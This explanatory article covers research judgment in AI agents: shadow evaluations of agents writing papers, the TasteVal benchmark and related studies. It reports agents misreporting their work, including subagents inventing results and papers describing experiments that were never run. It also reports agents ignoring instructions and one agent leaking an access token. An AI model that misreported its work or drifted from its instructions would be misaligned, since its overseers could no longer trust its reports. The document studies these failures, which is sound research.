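# Research judgment in AI agents: what open-ended projects show

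## What is research judgment, and where does it show in an agent's work?

Research judgment is the quality of decisions about what to study, what to test, how to interpret the results and when to stop. It became a practical question for AI agents once they could do most of the other work in a research project. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly calling tools, such as a command shell, a browser or a rented GPU, and using each result to choose the next call. It can work this way for days, searching the literature, writing code, running experiments and drafting the paper. The first prominent system to combine all of these steps was The AI Scientist (2024). *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes it as a pipeline from the research idea to a finished manuscript and an automated review of it.

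People still mostly decide the direction of research themselves. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, cites a risk assessment of agents inside four frontier AI labs by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The assessment found no evidence that any of the labs relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, describe a similar split in everyday work, where the researcher supplies the question and checks quality while agents search, code and draft. People may keep these decisions out of caution rather than because they have judged agents incapable of making them. To find out what agents can do, we need to look at cases where they make such decisions, and describing those cases requires a few more terms.

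### Agents, scaffolds and tasks

*Autoresearch*, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is about as simple as a research agent gets. As *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes it, the agent gets a program description and a metric, then repeatedly proposes a change to the code, trains briefly, and keeps the change only if the metric improves. That keep-or-discard rule belongs to the scaffold, the software around the language model, which includes the prompts, tools, memory, subagents and control loop. Anthropic's Claude Code is also a scaffold. The same model may behave quite differently in a different scaffold, so anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Some people call the scaffold a "harness", and the two terms are confused often enough that Hugging Face published *Harness,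 Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) to clarify them.

The trajectory of a run is its full record, including every message, action and result. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome using the example of a booking agent. The trajectory may end with a message announcing a successful booking, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A research agent can also produce an accurate paper that leaves out the hypotheses it dropped early on, which only the trajectory preserves.

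In a verifiable task, an automatic score decides whether the agent succeeded. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) give an example in *TasteVal*, where the agent chooses 500 million tokens of training data for a small fixed model from a pool of about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The score is the model's average prediction error on held-out text in those languages. An open-ended task has no agreed score, so someone must judge whether the result is worth having. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set an agent an open-ended question about the structure of the personas that language models take on and how far one can control them. The same subject can give rise to both kinds of task. The data-selection task, for example, would become open-ended if it asked what makes web text good training data without naming a score.

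### One small project, decision by decision

In an invented example, a team has trained a small language model to solve arithmetic word problems, and it gets 62% of them right. When the team adds one irrelevant sentence to each problem, such as "Her brother is 9", accuracy falls to 48%. The team gives an agent 100 GPU-hours and five days to find out why and, if possible, fix it.

Six decisions shape a research project: choosing the question, choosing a hypothesis, designing the test, interpreting the result, continuing or pivoting, and deciding what to claim. An agent that executes well but has poor judgment can make any of these decisions badly, even when its code runs, its numbers are right and its plots are tidy. These mistakes are easy to miss because they don't produce error messages.

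The team's request leaves open why the extra sentence hurts. It might be because the sentence contains a number, because it makes the text longer, or because the training data had no such sentences, and knowing which would tell the team what to change. The executor instead loops over twelve public models and measures the drop on each. This is sure to produce a correct table, but nobody on the team had doubted that the drop exists.

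"The model uses every number it finds" is a good hypothesis to test because, unlike the rival explanations, it predicts that an irrelevant sentence *without* a number should do almost no harm. The executor picks "more training data will reduce the drop", which is probably true whichever explanation is right, so confirming it rules none of them out. Kanke describes this failure when he writes that an agent proposing experiments with predictable outcomes uses its budget poorly even if it runs every one of them correctly.

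Suppose the agent has still picked the better hypothesis. It needs two sets of problems, one with irrelevant numbers and one with irrelevant sentences of equal length that contain no numbers. The executor writes 40 problems for each set by hand. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* problems is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For 40 problems and an accuracy near one half, that is about 8 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such sets is about 11. If the true difference is 13 points, a test of this size will miss it about four times in five at the usual significance threshold. With 1,000 problems per set, the error on the difference shrinks to about 2 points. With only 40, the executor will most likely find "no significant effect" and discard a correct hypothesis.

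On the larger test, adding sentences without numbers lowers accuracy by 1 point, and adding sentences with numbers lowers it by 14. So the agent retrains the model on problems that contain irrelevant numbers, and accuracy on the distracting problems rises from 48% to 51%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the score varies when one retrains the same model and changes only the random seed. If that spread has a standard deviation of 2 points, two single runs will routinely differ by about 3 points. The executor doesn't check this and records a gain of 3. Real agents do the same. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured the run-to-run spread in their first experiment, while the model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

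Suppose an agent runs a few more seeds, finds that a gain was noise, and has to decide what to do next. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which sorts research decisions into 24 types, gives four possible answers for this one: continue, modify, branch or abandon. An agent that only executes will continue, trying thirty learning rates because each run follows so naturally from the one before. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* describes the same tendency in automated loops with no outside source of direction, which settle into small refinements of whatever currently scores best. (This diagnosis is not entirely disinterested, because the paper presents a system meant to fix the problem.) An agent can also make the opposite mistake and drop a whole line of work after one failed run. The right choice depends on whether the next run could still change what one believes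 about the approach, and on how much time and compute it would take.

The agent then has to write up the result. The evidence supports a modest claim that in this one model, irrelevant numbers cause most of the drop in performance, and that one retraining recipe didn't help. The executor can report every number correctly and still conclude that language models cannot ignore irrelevant information and that training does not fix it, or qualify the finding so heavily that the team can't tell what it found.

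### Research taste and its parts

Many authors call some or all of this research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. They distinguish it from implementation, which means coding, debugging and running the experiments. Of the six decisions above, choosing the question is part of picking problems, choosing the hypothesis and the test is part of designing experiments, and the rest are mostly interpretation, though deciding when to quit draws on all three abilities. Kanke uses the word more narrowly, to mean judging, before the results are known, which experiments are worth running.

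There is no strong reason to expect these abilities to arrive together. An agent that designs an experiment on a scored task learns within hours whether it helped, and its developers can train on that signal, but a field may take years to settle whether a problem was worth picking, if it ever does. Interpreting a result also takes different knowledge, namely statistics and some suspicion about one's own code, while picking a problem takes a sense of what other people already know and what they would do with an answer. These reasons are only plausible, and a model that had read the whole literature might be rather good at picking problems.

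*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) divides taste differently, into generative and evaluative taste. Generative taste is the rate at which a system proposes novel lines of work before it has seen any score. Evaluative taste is how closely the system's score for a piece of research matches its true quality, which nobody can compute. A system can be weak in only one of these. It may produce plenty of original ideas but promote the wrong ones because its score is misleading, or it may have an excellent score but only routine ideas to apply it to. Varied starting ideas may help the second system but will do little for the first, which needs a better evaluator. Novelty is a weak proxy for good ideas, though, since a proposal can be new and pointless.

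Some evidence already suggests that agents' abilities are uneven. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, agents came up with hypotheses close to those of the human experts, then rejected them based on datasets too small to support any conclusion. In TasteVal, the best model outdid the human experts at reaching good scores with little compute, but the benchmark gives every model its problem, so it doesn't measure how well models choose problems.

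### Good decisions with bad outcomes

A poor decision can turn out well, so outcomes are an unreliable way to grade these decisions. The teaching page *Decision Chain* gives the example of a driver who goes without insurance for a year and has no accident. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) gives an everyday example of grading by outcome, in which a company judges its hiring decisions by how well the new employee performs.

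Research is full of such cases because so many of its decisions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose that in the arithmetic project an experiment takes 10 GPU-hours and has a 30% chance of revealing the cause of the drop, which would save 60 hours of blind retraining. The expected saving is 18 hours, so the agent should run the experiment, even though it will find nothing seven times in ten. The thirty learning rates are the reverse case. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of thirty runs will score about 4 points above their average even if the learning rate makes no difference. Someone who saw only the final results would praise the agent that tried thirty learning rates and fault the one whose experiment found nothing.

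People make this error even when they know better. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles and their outcomes. The students had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the outcome should not have affected their ratings, but they rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good. One of those experiments had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the bias again.

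A failed prediction is not a reliable sign of a failed experiment. Kanke had agents propose small experiments and state beforehand a threshold that the result would pass. Four of the proposals tested the same idea about errors in text generation, and all three reviewers, which were language models, judged that all four results supported it. The predictions came true for the three proposals that set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points, but failed for the one that set it at 8. Across the study, the reviewers found the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments whose predictions failed.

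Zeng and colleagues argue for scoring the decision itself, given what the agent knew at the time, because a run can fail at many points and the final result doesn't show which choices were appropriate. But it is hard to establish the right answer to score against. Their benchmark takes its answers from explicit rules written into a program. When an independent model answered 60 cases from an earlier version without seeing those answers, it agreed with the program on 15. The model may have had poor judgment, or the rules may be ones that a sensible researcher would dispute, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show which.

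### How the evidence arises

Most evidence about agents' research ability comes from scored tasks, which are cheap, repeatable and objective but cover only work whose success can be measured by a metric. Blind peer review can assess open-ended work. For example, the company Intology reported that the ACL 2025 conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, with people helping on the manuscript, the internal review and the reply to reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues distrust this kind of evidence. Two committees that reviewed the same papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a developer can submit many generated papers and mention only the accepted one. Kirgis and colleagues instead favor a form of expert grading called shadow evaluation, in which the agent works on the question of an unpublished paper and the paper's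 authors grade the result. These graders know the subject very well, but they are aware that a machine wrote the work and may prefer the approach they took themselves.

Evaluators usually score, review or grade the finished product. To see an agent's decisions, they have to read its trajectory, and what they find there is partly interpretation. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs in detail and still disagreed about whether the failures came from poor judgment, a lack of creativity or settling too early on one belief.

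## What happens when an agent gets a real research question and several days?

The most detailed answer so far comes from two shadow evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues published in August 2026. The questions came from two NeurIPS 2026 submissions, and the authors worded them without hinting at a promising route. One agent per question had six days to write a paper. The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

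### Two questions from unpublished papers

The first question was whether one can break a language model's persona, a fairly stable pattern of behavior, into traits, measure them, and control them by changing the model's weights. A common alternative, activation steering, leaves the weights alone and adjusts the signals passing through the network as it runs. The agent had to supply a method, evidence on whether the traits are independent of one another, and at least one test of whether changing them affects a behavior it had not trained the model for.

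The second question was about TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables. It takes a set of labeled rows and predicts the labels of new rows in one pass, with no training on that particular table. Its accuracy can fall without warning when the new rows come from a different population than the labeled ones. The agent had to design an alarm that sounds when accuracy has dropped materially but stays silent when changes in the data are harmless. The alarm could not rely on true labels for the new rows, because these arrive late or never. The method also had to exploit something peculiar to this type of network, so that it would work worse, or not at all, with an ordinary classifier. This task was open-ended too, because a program can score the alarm but not the argument for why it works.

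Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that works with models from several companies. Each had $3,000 of credit for model calls, a separate allowance of GPU time, a Linux machine and access to the open web. The agents could check their remaining money and time at any point and delegate work to subagents. One subagent reviewed the paper as a referee would, using only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review template. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

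In two pilot runs with the model's reasoning turned off, the agents committed to an approach too soon, skimmed the literature and returned inscrutable papers within a few days. For the main runs, the team turned reasoning up and blocked the agents from writing for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

The team stepped in three times. It patched a bug in OpenClaw, asked the agents to rewrite drafts that were too hard to follow, and moved the deadline from 120 hours to 144. It extended the deadline because the agents had handed in papers that their own referee rated a weak reject, and had listed what they would do with more time.

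### The Personas run

The Personas agent planned to compare three methods and scheduled 42 hours of exploration, but it explored for only five. It tried the first method, saw some basic positive results, and disregarded the other two.

The agent planned to lead the paper with the claim that traits it had trained into a model would carry over to behavior it had not trained. An early test showed no such transfer, so the agent dropped the claim and worked to make the negative finding as solid as it could. It replicated the result on Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and then on Llama 3.

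The agent worked carefully but addressed the wrong doubt. Running the same test on more models can show that the null result doesn't depend on the model, but not that the test could have detected transfer. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the paper, had doubts about whether it could. The agent had trained models on small sets of text that it wrote by hand or had a model generate. Africa thought this was largely why it failed to elicit the harmful behaviors it was looking for, which are hard to elicit anyway.

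The agent's own referee initially rejected the paper, scoring it 3 out of 10. The agent ran the follow-up experiments the referee demanded. It also gave a rival steering method the same training budget as its own, and that comparison overturned the paper's main claim. Eventually the agent reported that it was done, though it still rated the paper below a weak accept. Given another 24 hours, it spent nine of them on a new method, which failed decisively. It then recorded the failure and stopped. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the run used $1,130, a little over a third of the API credit.

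### The TabPFN run

The TabPFN agent explored for longer, into its second day, but still committed to its main finding 40 hours ahead of schedule. It considered six approaches and gave up each one after a failed experiment. Kirgis and colleagues write in their introduction that both agents had given up their most ambitious targets within ten hours, and in a footnote that the TabPFN agent had ruled out all six approaches within fourteen. Both figures can be right, since the agents began with their most ambitious ideas, but fourteen hours is the better figure for when this agent ran out of approaches, with more than 100 of its original 120 hours left.

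The agent argued that no such detector could exist instead of looking for a seventh, and spent the remaining days on a paper to that effect. Much of this work was competent. It traced repeated crashes on four rented GPU machines to a missing system directory and fixed the problem. When a repeat of the experiments on a second tabular model seemed to reverse the negative finding, it spot-checked the statistics and found an error. It also took the draft through ten rounds of AI review and revision, each ending in a weak reject. The agent stopped 3.5 hours before the original deadline, got the extension, and submitted its final version with two hours left, after another weak reject. R&D World puts its API spending at $1,235.

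### What the graders objected to

Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto graded the TabPFN paper, which made two negative claims. One was that a detector can't pick up concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and labels, p(*y*|*x*), changes while the input distribution p(*x*) stays the same. This is close to true by definition, because a batch without labels contains only *x*, and if p(*x*) hasn't changed, the batch looks the same as before.

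The other claim was that signals from inside the network give no advantage under covariate shift, where p(*x*) itself changes. The agent had tried a few signals, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no signal would. Nguyen called that "a huge leap". He added that in his experience those signals don't work, so the agent's experiments may well have been right even though its conclusion was too broad.

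The paper also proposed a detector that uses only the network's predictions. It beat two published methods on synthetic data, but its AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.76 on synthetic shifts to 0.60 on real ones. Nguyen thought the detector was either an existing method or part of one.

Africa's complaints about the Personas paper were mostly about unjustified choices. The five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) looked hand-picked, and the results didn't hold up when the agent tested ten. The agent trained the model on text full of words typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting such words, so a high count might show only that the model had picked up the vocabulary. The paper also reported that with equal capacity, changing the weights worked no better than steering the activations, which left the approach's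 purpose unclear.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

A real submission would have failed even sooner, because both papers ran onto a tenth page and NeurIPS allows nine.

The agents' AI referee had already raised many of these points. It objected that the Personas traits were the most favorable possible case for the method, and that finding no advantage on six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that none exists. It never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the serious criticisms alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They usually responded by narrowing a claim or adding a caveat, which corrects overclaiming but doesn't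 fix a weak experiment. By the end, Africa found the prose "dense and heavily hedged".

Both agents also put too much trust in their most lenient reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, ran this tool on 200 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. An acceptance from the tool is weak evidence because, judging by the text of its reviews, it would have accepted 76% of the papers that the conference accepted and 52% of those that the conference rejected.

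Kirgis and colleagues suggest that current models are better at judging research than at producing it, since the AI referee kept rejecting papers that deserved rejection. They admit they can't confirm this, because both papers were bad and a referee that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

### Five failure modes

Kirgis and colleagues identify five failure modes in the logs: poor judgment about what is good enough to publish, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, failure to back out of dead ends, poor awareness of resources, and instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following its instructions.

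The evidence on resources and instructions is the most solid because it can be counted. Neither agent used half of its API credit, although both were encouraged to spend it. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. The team guesses that models misjudge what they can do in an hour because they learned from human data. An agent could edit the paper hundreds of times in the last few hours, when a person would only have time to polish it.

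The agents did not always follow instructions. Each had one paid credit for refine.ink, the strongest of the AI reviewing tools, but one never used it. Both acknowledged the rules on exploration time early in the run and later ignored them. The team blames compaction, in which the scaffold summarizes older messages to make room for new ones and loses some detail.

Judgment, creativity and backtracking are harder to separate, as the coauthors' disagreement shows. The agents backtracked locally all the time, rerunning experiments and adding checks whenever a reviewer complained, but they never backtracked on a whole project, though they could have handed the question to a fresh subagent that knew nothing of the failed approach. The Personas agent came closest when it risked nine hours on a new method on the sixth day.

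The agents' early decisions also limited what they could do later. They tested their hypotheses in order, starting with the most ambitious, and rejected each one on a small or synthetic dataset. These tests were weak, so some of the rejected hypotheses may have deserved further testing. Working in this order left the agents with their weakest ideas. Africa observed during the run that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

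### What the agents did well

Before the runs, the team asked twelve of its collaborators what they expected. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about likely problems thought an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but that didn't happen. The agents debugged GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments, collected reviews through the web and by email, and typeset complete papers. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle a person had to fix.

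Both graders were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa also considered one result somewhat significant. Earlier work had found that training a model narrowly on harmful answers can make it misbehave much more broadly. The Personas agent trained a model only on the style of such answers, and the broad misbehavior didn't appear.

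The agents were also honest. The team checked the raw model calls and the code for reward hacking (attempts to earn a good score by deception) and found no significant cases. The agents dropped marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents invented or misrepresented a result in five cases, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught each one. (One agent did commit an access token to its code repository.) Nguyen, who gave the paper the lowest possible score, praised its honesty and said it sometimes overstated its own limitations.

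Some of the collaborators were more critical, arguing that settling early on a negative result resembles reward hacking. The team disagreed, because it defines reward hacking as tricking the evaluator into giving a high score, and these papers didn't do that. But the collaborators have a point about incentives. An honest negative result is the easiest paper to finish once the experiments fail, so an agent that must hand in something will tend to write one.

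### The repeat with another model

To check whether the results were specific to one model or scaffold, the team reran the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, with the same time and API budgets. If the agent stopped early, a loop had another copy of the model review the PDF, then gave the agent the review and had it continue.

Kirgis and colleagues report that this run reproduced nearly every failure mode. The experiments were again too small, and the draft made no new contribution, had badly formatted figures and lacked appendices. The agent also mismanaged its budget, but in the opposite way from Opus. It used up the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of that time trying different hypotheses and began to scale up a candidate only when most of the money was gone. It then had a few hundred dollars left for writing. Both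 problems show poor resource awareness, but a fix for one could easily make the other worse.

GPT-5.6 Sol did clearly better than the Opus agents in one respect. It found and used a dataset with a real shift, while they relied almost entirely on synthetic ones. It also registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. The paper's expert reviews cover only the two Opus papers, so the verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol's draft appears to be the team's own.

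### How much the two rejections prove

The team made only five runs on two questions, counting the pilots and the repeat. It defends the small sample by saying that the failures were consistent across runs and that grading at this depth takes experts days. The consistency makes it unlikely that the agents were just unlucky, but it can't show how they would do on other questions. The team says that agents might do better on incremental research that needs less creativity.

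The graders weren't blind, and each had his own paper on the same question to defend. They are also coauthors of the evaluation, and a member of its core team, Stephan Rabanser, is an author of the original TabPFN paper. In a side comment on his review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he wouldn't put this in a real review. It is an odd standard, because the agent had never seen his paper. The team replies that the agent's papers were unambiguously poor and invites other experts to judge for themselves. The AI referee had no competing paper and still listed the same main flaws. Bias might therefore have lowered a score from 3 to 2, but it probably doesn't explain the rejections.

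The agents also had to produce a paper, and the team concedes that this may have pushed the TabPFN agent toward a negative result. But it argues that a human researcher in the same position would have turned back much earlier, with time to try something else. That seems right for an agent with over 100 hours left, but the argument is weaker for the last day or two, when writing up a negative result may have been the most sensible thing to do.

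Another concern is that OpenClaw's bug may have contributed to the agent's problems. Each time the bug occurred, the scaffold reset the session and the agent lost some of its accumulated context. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. The team argues that the damage was small because the two papers didn't differ in quality, but the run with more resets scored slightly lower. Two runs are too few to show that the resets caused the difference. The Codex repeat addresses the concern better, because it had similar problems in a scaffold without that bug.

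A better scaffold might still have helped. Eight of the twelve collaborators thought beforehand that one might rescue a failed run. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news report from *Nature*, cites an outside expert who thought that a scaffold with tighter constraints would solve some of the problems. The team had given Claude Fable 5 the pilot logs and asked it to fix its scaffold. Fable 5 made broad changes based on a single run, which is much the same mistake that the research agents made, and none of the changes seemed to address the main problems.

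Members of the core team are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself into runaway superintelligence any time soon, and these results fit that view, as they acknowledge in the paper. They also recruited collaborators who disagree with them, published the forecasts, and released logs so that others could check their interpretation. But the TabPFN paper was still unpublished when the evaluation came out, so the team withheld that run's detailed logs, and outsiders could fully check only the Personas run. It is somewhat reassuring that the team prominently reported that the group's forecasts had been too pessimistic about engineering.

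The team could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic deliberately limits the model's abilities in frontier AI research. The team plans to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and, if it gets access, Fable 5 on a larger set of questions. According to Huxiu, the group is still improving its scaffold and testing. No results from the planned runs seem to have appeared by October 2026.

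### Four earlier attempts

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had already tried something similar with older models and much more human help. They built a pipeline of six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro, which proposed ideas by combining pairs of published papers and then planned the work. Claude Code, with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. Trehan and Chopra asked the researchers behind the source papers whether the ideas were good and feasible, then pursued four. Three failed during implementation or evaluation.

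One failed project tried to build a planning method for simulated environments by joining two existing systems, a learned model of the environment and a tree search, and training them together. Training was slow, and the run hit its time limits with 1% of the steps completed. The agent treated this as an error to fix and rewrote the code around a simpler, standard method, which it described as more efficient and in line with current research. The new code was more likely to run but no longer tested the original idea. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift and list it as a main cause of all three failures.

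The fourth attempt was a method for detecting jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, by measuring how much the meaning of the model's answers varies. The method didn't work well, and the resulting paper explained why. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted it as one of 48 papers from 254 valid submissions. The human reviewer gave it a borderline accept and noted that its contribution was mainly a negative result.

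The one success was therefore the same kind of paper that the TabPFN agent wrote. The TabPFN paper may simply have been worse, because it drew a general conclusion from a few failed attempts, while the Agents4Science paper explained a specific failure. But the standards also differed, and we can infer little from an acceptance at one venue about how the same work would do at another.

People also made many of the decisions that the later agents got wrong. The pipeline had an agent for deciding whether to revise an idea or a hypothesis, but it rarely ran because people ended most of the failed experiments. They also had to tone down overoptimistic claims about the results when they edited the paper. Trehan and Chopra list this overexcitement as a failure mode, in which the agents declared success despite obvious failures. In the shadow evaluations, Opus 4.8 was too cautious instead, and Africa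 complained that its hedging often hid what it had found. The newer model may be more cautious in general, or the agents may have learned from the constant AI reviews during the run that adding a caveat is the easiest way to answer a critic.

### A hundred and seventeen cheap papers

Zhang and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex and K2.5 in Kimi Code across 13 fields of computer science. They gave each agent a field and a short guideline for each stage of the research, and the agent decided the rest, including the topic. Each agent ran three times in each field, which produced 117 papers at about $9 each.

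The Stanford reviewer, which sees only the manuscript, gave Claude Code's papers a mean score of 5.45, close to the 5.42 average for human submissions to ICLR 2025. The authors then had all three agents review every paper with access to the code and logs, and scores fell for every system. No Claude Code paper averaged more than 6, while the guideline required 8 for acceptance. The authors conclude that none of the 117 papers reached the bar of a top venue. The reviewers were the same models that wrote the papers, and the authors' own inspection focused on integrity and left novelty to the AI scores. The individual grades are therefore less trustworthy than those of two experts reading on their own subject. But the agents worked in 13 fields, so two unlucky questions can't explain their failures.

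The inspection found that half of the papers had experiments that were too small. The share ranged from 26% for Claude Code to 82% for Kimi Code. Codex often labeled its work a pilot or feasibility study, which is candid but leaves the research question unanswered. One Codex paper introduced a benchmark of 12 items, and the Stanford reviewer gave the paper 6.3, well above the average of 5.59 for accepted ICLR papers.

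Agents ran small experiments at $9 a paper, and more money doesn't seem to fix this, at least when the agent decides how to spend it. In a rerun of the eight GPU-heavy fields, Codex had eight much faster GPUs instead of one, and its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The Opus agents in the shadow evaluations spent over a hundred times as much per paper, but they left most of their credit unused and still drew conclusions from small tests.

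A later test is closer to the shadow evaluations because scientists supplied the questions. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) asked researchers at US national laboratories to each contribute an unpublished follow-up to their own work and a list of conditions that a good paper must meet. The topics included plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine frontier agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. This extends the poor results beyond computer science, though the standard is strict and a failing paper could have missed one condition or many.

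The studies disagree sharply on honesty. Welleck reports that 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Among the 117 papers, the share whose reported results or settings didn't match the underlying files was 5% for Codex, 31% for Claude Code and 77% for Kimi Code. Kirgis and colleagues found no such misreporting in their final papers. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap. But the subagents in the Kirgis study did invent results, which stayed out of the papers only because the main agent had been told to check.

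## How well do agents do when the problem and the score are fixed?

Agents do much better when someone else has chosen the problem and written a program to score the answer. The best evidence comes from TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which separates decisions about experiments from the coding. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the two papers that the experts in the shadow evaluations rejected, had final scores on TasteVal's tasks about as high as the best human expert's. Newer models scored higher.

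### How TasteVal works

Two agents share the work. The Researcher, the model under test, decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. It can read the data, take notes and search the web, but it can't run code. The Coder, always Opus 4.8, runs each experiment on a single H100 GPU and reports the numbers without interpreting them or suggesting what to try next. If the Researcher leaves out something important, the Coder returns the request instead of guessing. Two monitoring models read the messages in each direction to stop the Researcher from dictating code and the Coder from leaking research advice or hidden scores.

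Jaffe and Sherburn illustrate this with the nine-language data-selection task. The Researcher starts with a simple baseline that gives each language an equal share of the 500 million tokens, about 55.5 million, with no filtering. The pool has only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the Coder has to go through the Zulu text more than four times. The Coder then trains the model and reports the error for each language, and the Researcher decides what to change.

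Each of the eight tasks allows 40 hours of GPU time and 120 hours of elapsed time. Experiments run one at a time, and only the hours when the GPU is busy count against the GPU budget, so a Researcher can think without using it up until the 120 hours end. It sees a validation score after each submission, but the final result is a test score that it never sees. The actual tasks are secret, which keeps solutions out of future training data but also prevents outsiders from checking them.

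The comparison group was 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They directed the same Coder under the same budgets, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. Each was paid to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model that matches the baseline has therefore matched the best of about three people.

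### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much GPU time a researcher needs to reach a given score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach the score ÷ model's GPU hours to reach it

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the lower of the two final scores, divided by the time the model took to reach it. If the expert finishes at hour 40 with a score the model reached at hour 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model takes all 40 hours to reach a score the expert passed at hour 4, the multiplier is 4/40 = 0.1.

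This measure leaves out how far a model goes after passing the expert. In the first example, the model gets a 2 whether it stops improving at hour 20 or goes on to a far better result. To reduce this problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with a reference near its own level (GPT-4, the human experts or Opus 5). They then convert the result into expert units, using models that can be measured against two neighboring references. The figures for the newest models therefore depend on a comparison with Opus 5 and a conversion factor that varies up to ninefold between tasks.

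Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs per task. The table shows some of the results and the final score, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
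| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| o3 | 0.08 (0.04–0.16) | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the standard setup whose whole interval lies above 1, so Fable 5.1 and Astra may be no more efficient than the best expert. All three models are much cheaper than an expert, though. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, while an expert's cost $9,123, including salary.

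Splitting the work between a Researcher and a Coder doesn't seem to distort the results much. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did the whole job itself and 0.84 when it worked with a separate Coder.

Beating the experts also doesn't mean an agent uses its hardware well. *ComputeWise* (2026) fixed the result agents had to reach and measured how long they took on simulated GPUs. Their median time was 1.44 times that of a comparison schedule. That figure is probably worse than typical, because the nine tasks were chosen for their persistent waste and the comparison schedules used job lengths the agents didn't know. TasteVal largely avoids the scheduling problem by allowing only one experiment at a time.

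### Why only one of the two measures accelerates

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. Final scores doubled about every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, with no similar acceleration.

A small rise in the final score can come with a large rise in the compute multiplier because extra GPU time improves the score less and less. Late in a project, an expert may need many more hours to raise the score slightly, so a model that ends up only slightly ahead has saved a lot of time. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the final score rose by 13% while the compute multiplier nearly tripled.

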